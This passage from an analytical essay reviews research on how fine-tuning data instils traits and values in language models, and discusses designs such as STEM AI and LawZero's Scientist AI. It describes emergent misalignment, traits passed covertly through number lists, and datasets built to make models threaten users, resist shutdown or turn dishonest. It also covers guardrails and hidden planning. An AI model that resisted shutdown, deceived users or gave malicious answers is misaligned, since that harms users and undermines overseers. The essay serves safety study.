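where x is the model's internal activity on the prompt before fine-tuning and c is its average activity on the training prompts. After fine-tuning, the models gave more malicious answers to the closer prompts. The rank correlation between distance and malice averaged −0.73 over twelve combinations of model and data, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning. Models that had merely been told to play an evil character did not show this pattern, so Li and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning does something other than switch the persona.

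The format of the data also mattered. Rewriting medical advice as computer code, or insecure code as advice, without changing the content, reduced the rate of misaligned answers by 52.5 per cent on average. This is hard to explain if the model responds only to what the data imply about their author.

These results show that emergent misalignment is uneven, but they do not rule out a change of persona, since some prompts may evoke a newly strengthened character more than others. The correlation is also less impressive than it looks, because the researchers averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and chose the network layer that gave the best result. Their automatic judge agreed only moderately with a human rater. Distance alone also does not explain Betley's educational control. A request for flawed code to show a class is presumably about as far from a question about ruling the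 world as any other request for code, yet only the ordinary requests led to malicious answers.

Training may also produce more than one bad character. Li and colleagues looked for the direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to misalignment. Training on bad medical advice and bad financial advice gave similar directions, with a cosine of 0.77, but the directions from medical advice and insecure code were unrelated, at −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from a model trained on bad medical advice made it more misaligned. Wang and colleagues had also noticed that models trained on insecure code more often mentioned wanting control, while those trained on wrong advice more often gave harmful advice.

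Further fine-tuning can reverse both a model's misalignment and its recovery, so neither looks much like a settled value. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a misaligned GPT-4o on 120 examples of secure code, and its misalignment almost disappeared. Correct health advice worked nearly as well, leaving 0.5 per cent of answers misaligned. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports a similarly quick recovery in other models but attributes most of it to a difference in the length of the answers. Even after the researchers evened out the lengths, they could make the models misaligned and aligned again in repeated cycles.

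### Traits that pass through numbers

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) reported that one model can pass a trait to another through text that never mentions it, an effect called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They instructed a "teacher" model to love cats and had it continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They then discarded every answer that contained anything besides numbers and fine-tuned a "student" model on 10,000 of the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes said the cat. Cloud and colleagues found such effects with numbers, code and written reasoning, and the traits passed on included misalignment.

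In one of Nief and colleagues' tests, the trait was a love of wolves. The student, a Qwen model with seven billion parameters, mentioned wolves in up to 50.4 per cent of its answers about its preferences, compared with 8.9 per cent before training. But it did so only when the conversation began with the same instructions as in training. When the researchers removed the sentence telling the model that it was Qwen, the figure fell to 12.9 per cent.

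The effect also depended on how they trained the student. They used LoRA, a cheap method that leaves a model's original table of weights W₀ alone and adds a correction made from two much thinner tables, B and A:

W = W₀ + (α / r) × BA.

Here r, the rank, is the width of the thin tables, and α controls the size of the correction. For a table with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, ordinary fine-tuning can change 16 million numbers, while LoRA with a rank of 8 changes only 64,000. The wolf effect was 20.8 per cent at rank 8, 50.4 per cent at rank 32 and 10.3 per cent at rank 512, and it disappeared with ordinary fine-tuning. Nief and colleagues suggest that a student with a limited correction can match the teacher's slight bias towards certain digits only through a shortcut that also makes it favour wolves.

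This may not be the whole explanation. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's service. OpenAI has not published details of how that service trains a model. The effect could therefore be more robust in some large models than in Qwen.

Zur and others proposed that the trait passes from teacher to student through entangled tokens, meaning tokens that a model cannot make more probable without also making certain unrelated ones more probable. A number might be entangled with "wolf", for example. Which tokens are entangled depends on the model's weights, so if this is right, the trait should pass only between models that started from the same or very similar weights, as the teacher and student do in the usual experiment.

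On that condition, scientific text partly written by AI should not be a serious source of hidden traits. Many scientists now use language models to help write their papers, but a science model trained from scratch would start from random weights that it shared with none of those models. It would also be fully trained rather than trained with LoRA. The risk would be greater if a developer had one copy of a model write textbooks and then fine-tuned another copy on them. Any model, however, could pick up traits that are visible in the text, as phi-1.5 may have done from its machine-written textbooks.

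### Ordinary-looking data with side effects

Insecure code and lists of numbers would look odd to anyone checking a training set. Ye and colleagues automated a search for data that would look normal but have similar effects. In one of their methods, a language model writes about 150 questions and answers from a short description of a dataset. The researchers fine-tune a small Qwen model on them and measure how often it shows a chosen behaviour. Other models judge whether the data look natural and whether they give the effect away. The search keeps the descriptions that do best, makes small changes to them and repeats the process.

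The team searched for datasets that would induce eight behaviours, including threatening the user, resisting shutdown, acting distressed, preferring academia and talking as though it were the nineteenth century. The search and three other methods produced 9,119 candidate datasets. A stronger model rechecked the results and confirmed that 6,575 of the datasets raised the chosen behaviour above its normal rate. One of these consists of everyday questions unrelated to distress and looks as natural as real post-training data, but a model trained on it responded to criticism with repeated apologies. Most of the effects extended beyond the small Qwen model, as 72 per cent of the datasets also worked on all five other models the team tried.

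Experts found the effects hard to predict. Twenty-one machine-learning researchers read a selection of 64 datasets and guessed which of the eight behaviours each one would cause. They were right in 63 per cent of trials, while GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model from OpenAI, was right in 86 per cent. Random guessing would have scored 50 per cent, because many datasets caused several behaviours and any of them counted as correct. When only the behaviour targeted by the search counted, the researchers scored 21 per cent and the model 57 per cent, compared with 12.5 per cent for random guessing.

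The higher set of figures overstates the model's ability. When the model missed the intended behaviour, it usually answered "resisting shutdown", which 67 per cent of the datasets in the study happened to cause. Someone who always gave that answer would have scored slightly higher than the researchers. The model's advantage in identifying the intended behaviour is more convincing and suggests that the data contain clues that people overlook.

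Ye and colleagues think resistance to shutdown was so common because training on almost any questions and answers made the small model more willing to engage with questions about shutdown. Before fine-tuning, it had often answered them with a disclaimer or a standard refusal. Some side effects may thus arise because a model loses an earlier behavior, not because it acquires a new aim. Similarly, further training on chemistry weakened the safety training of Minder and colleagues' models.

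The researchers went looking for data that had such effects, so the number of datasets they found is weak evidence of how often ordinary data have them. The effects were often modest, and some did not reappear when the team trained on the same dataset again. All the data were artificial. Still, the collection establishes that a person cannot make sure a dataset is harmless just by reading it, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to keep values out of a model by choosing factual text.

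Ye and colleagues say that a dataset of business skills made Anthropic's commercial model Claude Opus 4.7 less honest, and that this was discovered after the model's release. The original account, in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next model, Opus 4.8, is less specific. Anthropic found that training Opus 4.7 in business skills and in dealing with hostile AI agents had contributed to misaligned behaviour, including dishonesty. It left this training out of Opus 4.8, which did not misbehave in the same way in a simulated vending business but was easier to cheat and worse at negotiating.

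Anthropic gives no figure for the effect and does not describe the training material. The two models also differed in other ways that may have contributed to the improvement. The case is weaker evidence about value-free data than it first appears, because learning to bargain with people who lie could easily teach a model to bluff. It does show that the same training can produce both a useful skill and an undesirable trait, even when the developer has strong reasons to separate them.

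### Whether a model trained on science would react in the same way

The assistants in these experiments had already been pretrained on a wide range of writing and then post-trained. A few thousand examples were enough to change their conduct, probably because the examples brought out characters that the models had already learned. In a scientific pretraining corpus, errors and old names would come from many authors and be mixed with a much larger amount of reliable modern work. The model would mostly learn to tell these authors apart. StarCoderBase, for example, learned to write insecure code from the programs in its training data, but those flaws did not all come from an assistant answering a user. The experiments are therefore a better guide to what might happen if someone fine-tuned a science model on technical data than to the effects of pretraining.

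Such a model might not have learned the character that fine-tuning on wrong answers brings out in GPT-4o. The features Wang and colleagues identified were most active on toxic speech, satire, fan fiction and scathing reviews, all of which would be rare in a mostly factual corpus. A model trained on science would have to associate a series of wrong mathematical answers with some other kind of author, which could be a weak student or a researcher who makes up results. Fine-tuning on wrong answers might then make the model careless or fraudulent in its own work without making it any more likely to suggest robbing a bank.

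Criminologists, historians and psychiatrists write about cruel and dishonest people, and AI safety papers describe AI systems that deceive their developers. A science model could learn a good deal about malice if its corpus included these fields, but mostly from third-person descriptions of malicious people rather than their own words. Minder and colleagues found that third-person comments hardly shaped a model's character, though they tested principles, not descriptions of malicious people. An AI system in a safety paper might be easier for the model to imitate, because these papers sometimes reproduce what the system wrote.

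If misalignment instead spreads to prompts that a model represents as similar to its training data, as Li and colleagues suggest, a science model could give harmful answers to technical questions close to the ones it was fine-tuned on, whether or not it had a villainous character to imitate. It would still need information about what makes an answer harmful, which toxicology papers could provide. It is hard to guess how far the harm would spread to personal conversations, such as one about loneliness, because a model trained on little conversation might represent all personal questions as alike.

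Factual data might also bring out a good character. If flawed code implies a dishonest programmer, careful laboratory records that include the failed experiments should imply an honest scientist. A model trained on science would have learned this character well, so a small amount of such data might make it more honest about evidence in general. In the closest result, correct health advice restored GPT-4o's good conduct, but GPT-4o was returning to the character that OpenAI had given it in post-training. A base model trained on science would have no considerate assistant character to return to. Records of careful experiments would also be weak evidence that their author was kind to strangers, unless kindness and care with evidence went together in the papers the model had read.

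The effect of fine-tuning on old bird names seems the most likely to carry over to a model trained only on scientific texts. A corpus with digitised natural history would contain much writing by nineteenth-century naturalists, and without novels or newspapers, this might be the source of most of what the model knew about the period. Fine-tuning the model on old species names, perhaps to help a museum with its catalogue, could then also lead it to rank human races as Samuel Morton did.

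## Designs that rely on a model learning facts without acquiring values

Some researchers want to build a model that knows values without holding them, though such a model is usually seen as a danger. They doubt that anyone can reliably give a machine good aims, and a system with no aims of its own has no bad ones. It could still answer questions about drugs or bridges, and people would decide what to do with the answers. These designs assume that a system can be highly intelligent with no goal at all. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which allows any level of intelligence to go with any goal, leaves open whether this is possible.

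Two of these designs take opposite approaches to knowledge about people. STEM AI would know as little about people as possible, so it would not know or hold human values. Scientist AI would learn all it could about people, including their values, but have no preference about what happens.

### STEM AI

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes STEM AI as a model trained only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. Its developers would inspect its internal workings with transparency tools to check that it was not thinking about anything else.

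In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant argued for avoiding models of people. Hubinger explains that a system without a detailed model of human behaviour would be much worse at tricking us. It also could not easily learn to seek the approval of the people who label its training data, since it would have no concept of them. Hubinger adds that modelling an agent such as a human makes a model more likely to become an agent itself. According to the persona selection model, language models learn to act by first learning to predict characters, which supports this concern.

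Hubinger judged each proposal partly on outer alignment, meaning whether we would like a model that really pursued its training objective. He thought STEM AI would probably fail this test, because the best possible problem-solver would probably seek things that help with almost any problem, such as more computing power, and this would bring it into conflict with people.

Inner alignment is the problem of ensuring that a trained model pursues its training objective and not some other goal. The hope with STEM AI is that a model that considers only technical problems will never become the ideal problem-solver that Hubinger feared. He doubted that this restriction would be enough, because a model that thinks only about mathematics might design another model that thinks about the rest of the world. Developers would therefore have to prevent the model from searching for ways to reach goals, or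 make sure that any such search was myopic, judging outputs by a fixed standard and ignoring their later effects. Hubinger expected both to be easier if the model knew nothing about people.

He was also unsure whether STEM AI could compete with other kinds of AI. Machine learning had made progress in theorem proving and protein folding by 2020, but he could not tell whether this would keep pace with progress in language. A system confined to technical problems would be useless for many jobs, though cures for major diseases might be worth more than anything other systems could offer. His most serious criticism was that STEM AI could not help align later systems, because that work requires thinking about people. It could produce powerful new technology for building AI without making the resulting systems safer.

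### How much science is free of people

A corpus like Galactica's, which included medical papers and Wikipedia, would contain far too much about humans for STEM AI. Even a physics textbook contains information about its author and readers. It gives the strength of gravity on their planet, and the order of its exercises shows what students find difficult. A capable model might infer a good deal about them from these clues.

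These leaks might do little harm at first, because knowing that students struggle with rotating frames is far from knowing how to deceive a laboratory director. But more capable models would infer more from the same textbook, and the restriction matters most for those models.

Developers could reduce how much a model learns about human values by training it only on formal proofs, simulations and protein structures, but they would lose much of what makes science useful. People could still ask the model for a molecule that binds to a certain protein without saying why they wanted it. However, the model could not predict whether the drug would make patients too miserable to keep taking it, because that requires some knowledge of what patients find unpleasant, and so of what they value.

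Developers also cannot turn a general-purpose model into STEM AI just by training it further on science. The model's earlier training included web text, and more training on science would not reliably remove what it learned about people. The model could retain a good understanding of people but lose some of its safeguards, as Minder and colleagues' models did after training on chemistry.

### Understanding without preference

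Scientist AI is a project of LawZero, a non-profit organisation launched by Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal. *The Scientist AI*, by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, says the project's guiding principle is that understanding "can be disentangled from preference over how the world unfolds". The paper compares the system to the laws of physics, since gravity pulls an apple down in the same way whether the person asleep under the tree is good or bad.

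The comparison with physical laws shows that a description of the world can be free of preferences, but not that a system can learn such a description without acquiring preferences. A law does not learn anything, and the physicists who understand it have preferences like everyone else. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* acknowledges that scientists have biases and allegiances, and says the aim is to build something more like a network of theories that people can question.

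Fornasiere and colleagues divide agency into three parts: the actions available to a system, its preferences about outcomes, and its intelligence. They want to increase intelligence while limiting the other two. By their definition, a chess engine has a goal because it prefers winning to losing. A language model that only predicts text has no goal, but post-training can easily give it one. Even without a goal, it often acts like an agent because it imitates people. On this view, a base model trained on science would start without goals but might still imitate the ambitions of scientists.

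The central component of Scientist AI is a predictor, which receives a statement and returns the probability that it is true. In LawZero's example, the predictor gives a probability of 0.05 for rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030. Ideally, this probability would be a Bayesian posterior. To calculate it, the predictor would start with every possible causal explanation of the world, treat simpler ones as more probable, increase the probability of those that fit the evidence, and combine their predictions. Nobody can do this exactly, so developers would train a neural network to approximate it. A second component would generate explanations for the predictor to evaluate. Fornasiere and colleagues think this component could safely produce misleading arguments, as long as the predictor evaluated them neutrally.

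### Separating what is true from what someone wrote

An ordinary language model learns to continue a text as its author would, including imitating the author's mistakes and purposes. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes rewriting the training data to avoid this. Direct measurements, the output of computer programs and proven statements would appear as facts. Almost everything else would become a record that a particular source made a claim at a particular time. For instance, "The Sun revolves around the Earth" would become a record that Ptolemy wrote this, which is true even though the claim is false.

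For each recorded claim, the predictor must also estimate whether the claim itself is true. Bayes' theorem shows why repetition alone should not persuade it. If F is the statement that the Earth is flat and R is a record of someone saying so, then

odds of F after R = odds of F before R × P(R | F) / P(R | not F).

If a society would publish a leaflet saying the Earth is flat whatever the Earth's shape, the likelihood ratio is 1, so even a million copies leave the odds of a flat Earth unchanged. But if a survey team would report a flat Earth 90 per cent of the time if it were flat and 0.1 per cent if it were not, its report would multiply those odds by 900.

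The same method applies to moral claims. People disagree about whether "torture is wrong" can be true the way a measurement can, but they can agree on whether a certain person said it. The predictor could therefore learn who condemns torture and what an ethics committee would say about surgery on rats. It would know these values as facts about people. Even if some moral claims are true, Bengio and colleagues do not guarantee that the predictor would discover which ones.

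They specify what the rewriting must achieve but give no finished procedure, and sorting scientific text would take some judgement. For instance, it would be a mistake to record all three conflicting tumour counts in Douglas's dioxin example as facts. The rule of treating doubtful cases as claims handles this well, because the predictor could estimate the true number from the three reports. Words such as "abuse" are harder to handle. If someone asks the predictor whether a patient abuses a drug, it has to apply a concept that may depend on what people disapprove of, even if it disapproves of nothing itself.

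Earlier experiments give mixed evidence on whether rewriting claims as second-hand reports would stop a model from absorbing values. Minder and colleagues failed to instill values with third-person comments, which suggests that it would help. But Tice and colleagues' descriptions of well-behaved AIs did influence their models, apparently because the models then had to act as AIs. A predictor that only returns probabilities would not have to do this, so restricting its output may matter as much as rewriting the claims.

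### Training that ignores consequences

A predictor could also become more accurate by changing the world. LawZero describes a footballer in Brazil's World Cup team who wants to predict the result correctly. He can predict that Brazil will lose and then play badly on purpose.

To avoid rewarding this, Bengio and colleagues propose consequence-invariant training, which would score the predictor only on how well it explains a fixed set of data. Developers could not reward an answer for its effects, or choose between versions of the predictor by how well they did after release. Data on what happened after release could be used only in a later training run. The method would also forbid the common commercial practice of keeping whichever version users like best, because that selects for the effects of the answers.

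The predictor would still need to forecast the effects of its own answers. Suppose announcing a 10 per cent chance of a bank failure leaves the chance at 10 per cent, but announcing 80 per cent starts a panic that raises it to 80 per cent. Either answer would be correct if announced. During training, the predictor would answer only questions of the form "If you answered 80 per cent, how likely would the failure be?" Separate code would then choose between the two correct answers by a published rule, such as preferring the one that leads to less harm. Fornasiere and colleagues say getting accurate answers to such hypothetical questions is an open problem.

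Bengio and colleagues define the absence of preference as a kind of mathematical symmetry. In one of their examples, a number moves up or down by one at each step, and the predictor's forecast influences which way it goes. A predictor could push the number towards 10 by forecasting "up" whenever it was below 10 and "down" whenever it was above. If up and down are otherwise equivalent, a symmetrical predictor cannot do this, because it would have to push just as strongly towards −10. But it could still push the number towards zero, which stays the same when up and down are swapped. The symmetry therefore rules out many hidden aims, but not all.

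### The formal safety argument

Training might still produce a dangerous predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if releasing its answers, even with a safety check, would raise the risk of some specified harm by more than an agreed amount. They group possible predictors by their loss, a measure of how far their answers are from the ideal posterior. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of loss among randomly initialised networks, and let C be the most by which training can multiply that share. They prove that at every step of training,

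P(the predictor is dangerous) ≤ C × R.

If one predictor in a billion were dangerous before training, and training multiplied this share by at most 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. The proof is short once we assume that C exists, so the argument depends on whether C and R are actually small.

Bengio and colleagues expect R to be small because the harms they consider would require many coordinated mistakes. They imagine a chatbot that gradually damages the mental health of 100 people. To allow this, the predictor might have to underestimate the danger in 100 messages to each person, or 10,000 in all. If it made each mistake independently with a probability of 1 per cent, the chance of making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They expect C to be small because training never rewards a predictor for its effects on the world, so it does not favour dangerous predictors.

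The chatbot calculation treats errors as independent. It is only an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence, but a neural network's errors could share a cause. A predictor that had never learned that flattery can be harmful might misjudge all 10,000 messages for the same reason. One internal change can also affect many answers at once, as the "toxic persona" feature did in GPT-4o, although the predictor, unlike GPT-4o, is designed not to imitate people. In a more detailed version of their argument, Bengio and colleagues allow that dangerous predictors may not be rare if the harmful errors follow directions in which predictors with similar losses commonly differ.

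The argument also assumes that nobody has designed the prior or the data to steer the system towards harm. It requires the ideal posterior to be safe enough when used with the safety check, so there must be enough evidence to recognise the relevant dangers. It does not cover harm from isolated accidental errors, such as a wrong answer that leads a hospital to give a fatal dose.

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a press release, says that the chance of training a dangerous system is extremely small under clearly stated conditions. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the conditions require two numbers, C and R, to be small. Bengio and colleagues say that neither can be calculated directly in practice. Researchers could disprove an estimate of R by finding many dangerous predictors with similar losses, but failing to find any would not confirm it.

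### Who sets the limit

The safety check, which Bengio and colleagues call a guardrail, uses the predictor to estimate the harm that an answer or action would cause. Suppose an AI agent proposes switching a town's water supply to a new disinfectant, and the predictor gives a 3 per cent chance that this will cause serious illness. A 1 per cent limit on that risk would block the switch and a 5 per cent limit would allow it, even though the predictor has learned the same facts in both cases.

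By the reasoning about inductive risk, designers who set a limit of 1 per cent treat an outbreak of illness as 99 times as bad as wrongly blocking a safe switch. With a 5 per cent limit, they treat it as 19 times as bad. Neither figure comes from the predictor. Bengio and colleagues say the designers must choose the limits and define the harm, and that these are normative decisions.

Their actual rule compares the odds of harm with and without the system's answer. If the new disinfectant carries a 3 per cent chance of illness, the odds are about 0.031. Switching to it would multiply the odds by about 1.2 in a town where the old disinfectant carried a 2.5 per cent chance of the same illness, and by about 309 in a town where the old chance was 0.01 per cent. A guardrail that blocked anything that at least doubled the odds would allow the switch in the first town and block it in the second.

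This comparison avoids blaming the system for dangers that already exist, but it can allow large increases in risk. An action that raised the chance of illness from 30 to 40 per cent would pass the same guardrail, because it would multiply the odds by only about 1.6. The rule is also based on the assumption that staying silent is the cautious choice, which is often reasonable, but not when a doctor urgently needs to know how to treat an overdose.

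Small risks can also add up. If 100 separate actions each carried an independent 0.9 per cent chance of serious harm, all of them would pass a limit of 1 per cent per action, but the chance that at least one would cause serious harm would be about 60 per cent. Bengio and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest giving the system a total risk budget to divide among its answers, but they leave the details to future work.

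Defining harm is harder than setting a numerical threshold. If the definition covers only serious injury to people, the guardrail will approve surgery on rats without anaesthetic, even if the predictor is 99 per cent sure that the rats will suffer. Bengio and colleagues admit that writing a definition able to withstand determined optimisation might amount to solving the whole alignment problem. They reply that theirs does not have to be perfect, because it affects only the guardrail and their analysis of the system. That is a good answer to the worry that a bad definition would give the predictor bad aims. But the guardrail is the only part of the system that would act on concern for the rats, so a definition that omits them leaves them unprotected.

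LawZero says that its predictor can estimate whether an action is likely to violate a moral principle but does not care about the principle, and it regards this as an advantage. The values would come from people, who could inspect and change them. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, the designers would supply the normative assumptions openly.

### Hidden aims

Critics may doubt that a powerful predictor can avoid having aims. To predict a chess champion's moves, a system has to work out good chess moves. Hubinger raised this problem for microscope AI, a related proposal in which people would study a predictive model's knowledge without letting it act. A model that can identify the best action for someone in a given situation probably has to search for that action, so modelling the world is hard to separate from planning. He also cited Paul Christiano's argument that a perfect predictor might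 contain deceptive planning, though he noted that this might not happen in systems that people could build.

Bengio and colleagues reply that predicting what an agent would do is different from choosing answers to achieve a goal. Their predictor would keep no memory between questions, making long plans harder to carry out. It would also have to explain its more complex predictions in ordinary language, and training would penalise inconsistent explanations. If the best explanation of the data involved a malicious agent, an honest predictor would expect harm from that agent, so the guardrail would become more cautious.

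They concede that a network could have beliefs that never appear in its stated reasons. But a hidden planner would have to make many coordinated errors to cause serious harm, and they expect such predictors to be rare. This reply again assumes that C and R are small, so it won't reassure anyone who doubts that.

### Agents built on top of the predictor

People could also give the system aims deliberately. The original proposal, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), acknowledges that anyone with access to the predictor could turn it into an agent. They would ask it how to achieve a goal, such as building a weapon, then carry out the answer, report what happened and ask again. The predictor would not need to have that goal itself.

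Fornasiere and colleagues would therefore let members of the public ask only about facts, not about how an agent would behave, such as what an expert chemist would do to make a drug. Someone could still list 1,000 recipes and ask for the probability that each one works. LawZero considers a similar case, in which a user asks whether certain steps will produce a deadly toxin. The predictor puts the chance at 55 per cent but also estimates a 30 per cent chance that answering will lead to harm, so the guardrail withholds the answer. This defence works only if the operator keeps the guardrail switched on.

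Some uses, such as running a laboratory, would require an agent rather than a system that only answers questions. Bengio and colleagues would put the agency into separate code whose goals people could read, and have the guardrail check that code's actions. Their safety argument doesn't cover such agents, people who misuse an honest predictor, or interactions between several predictors.

### Cost and testing

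Building a Scientist AI could be very expensive. When Bengio launched LawZero, he said that a guardrail has to be at least as intelligent as the agent it monitors, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. LawZero started with $30 million and just over a dozen researchers. He hoped to demonstrate the method on a smaller scale and then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for a predictor as large as the leading models.

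Bengio and colleagues argue that a predictor could learn as much as an ordinary language model from the same data and computing power. But someone would first have to rewrite a very large amount of text. The design also calls for training from random weights, so developers could not save money by starting from an existing model, which would already have learned to imitate people.

Fornasiere and colleagues say they are evaluating each component at increasing scales, but they report no results. LawZero has published an experimental study, but it tested ordinary language models, not the predictor. The study tested whether these models can recognise dropout and random noise in their own internal activity. Dropout switches off parts of a network at random. Developers have used it during training, so a model that recognised it might be able to tell when it was being trained.

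Bengio and colleagues suggest a cheaper experiment, fine-tuning an existing language model on rewritten data and comparing its safety and reasoning with those of ordinary models. They also propose asking a predictor both whether a claim is true and whether a certain source would make it. If the predictor gave the same answer to both questions even when the source was unreliable, the rewriting would have failed to separate facts from what people say about them.
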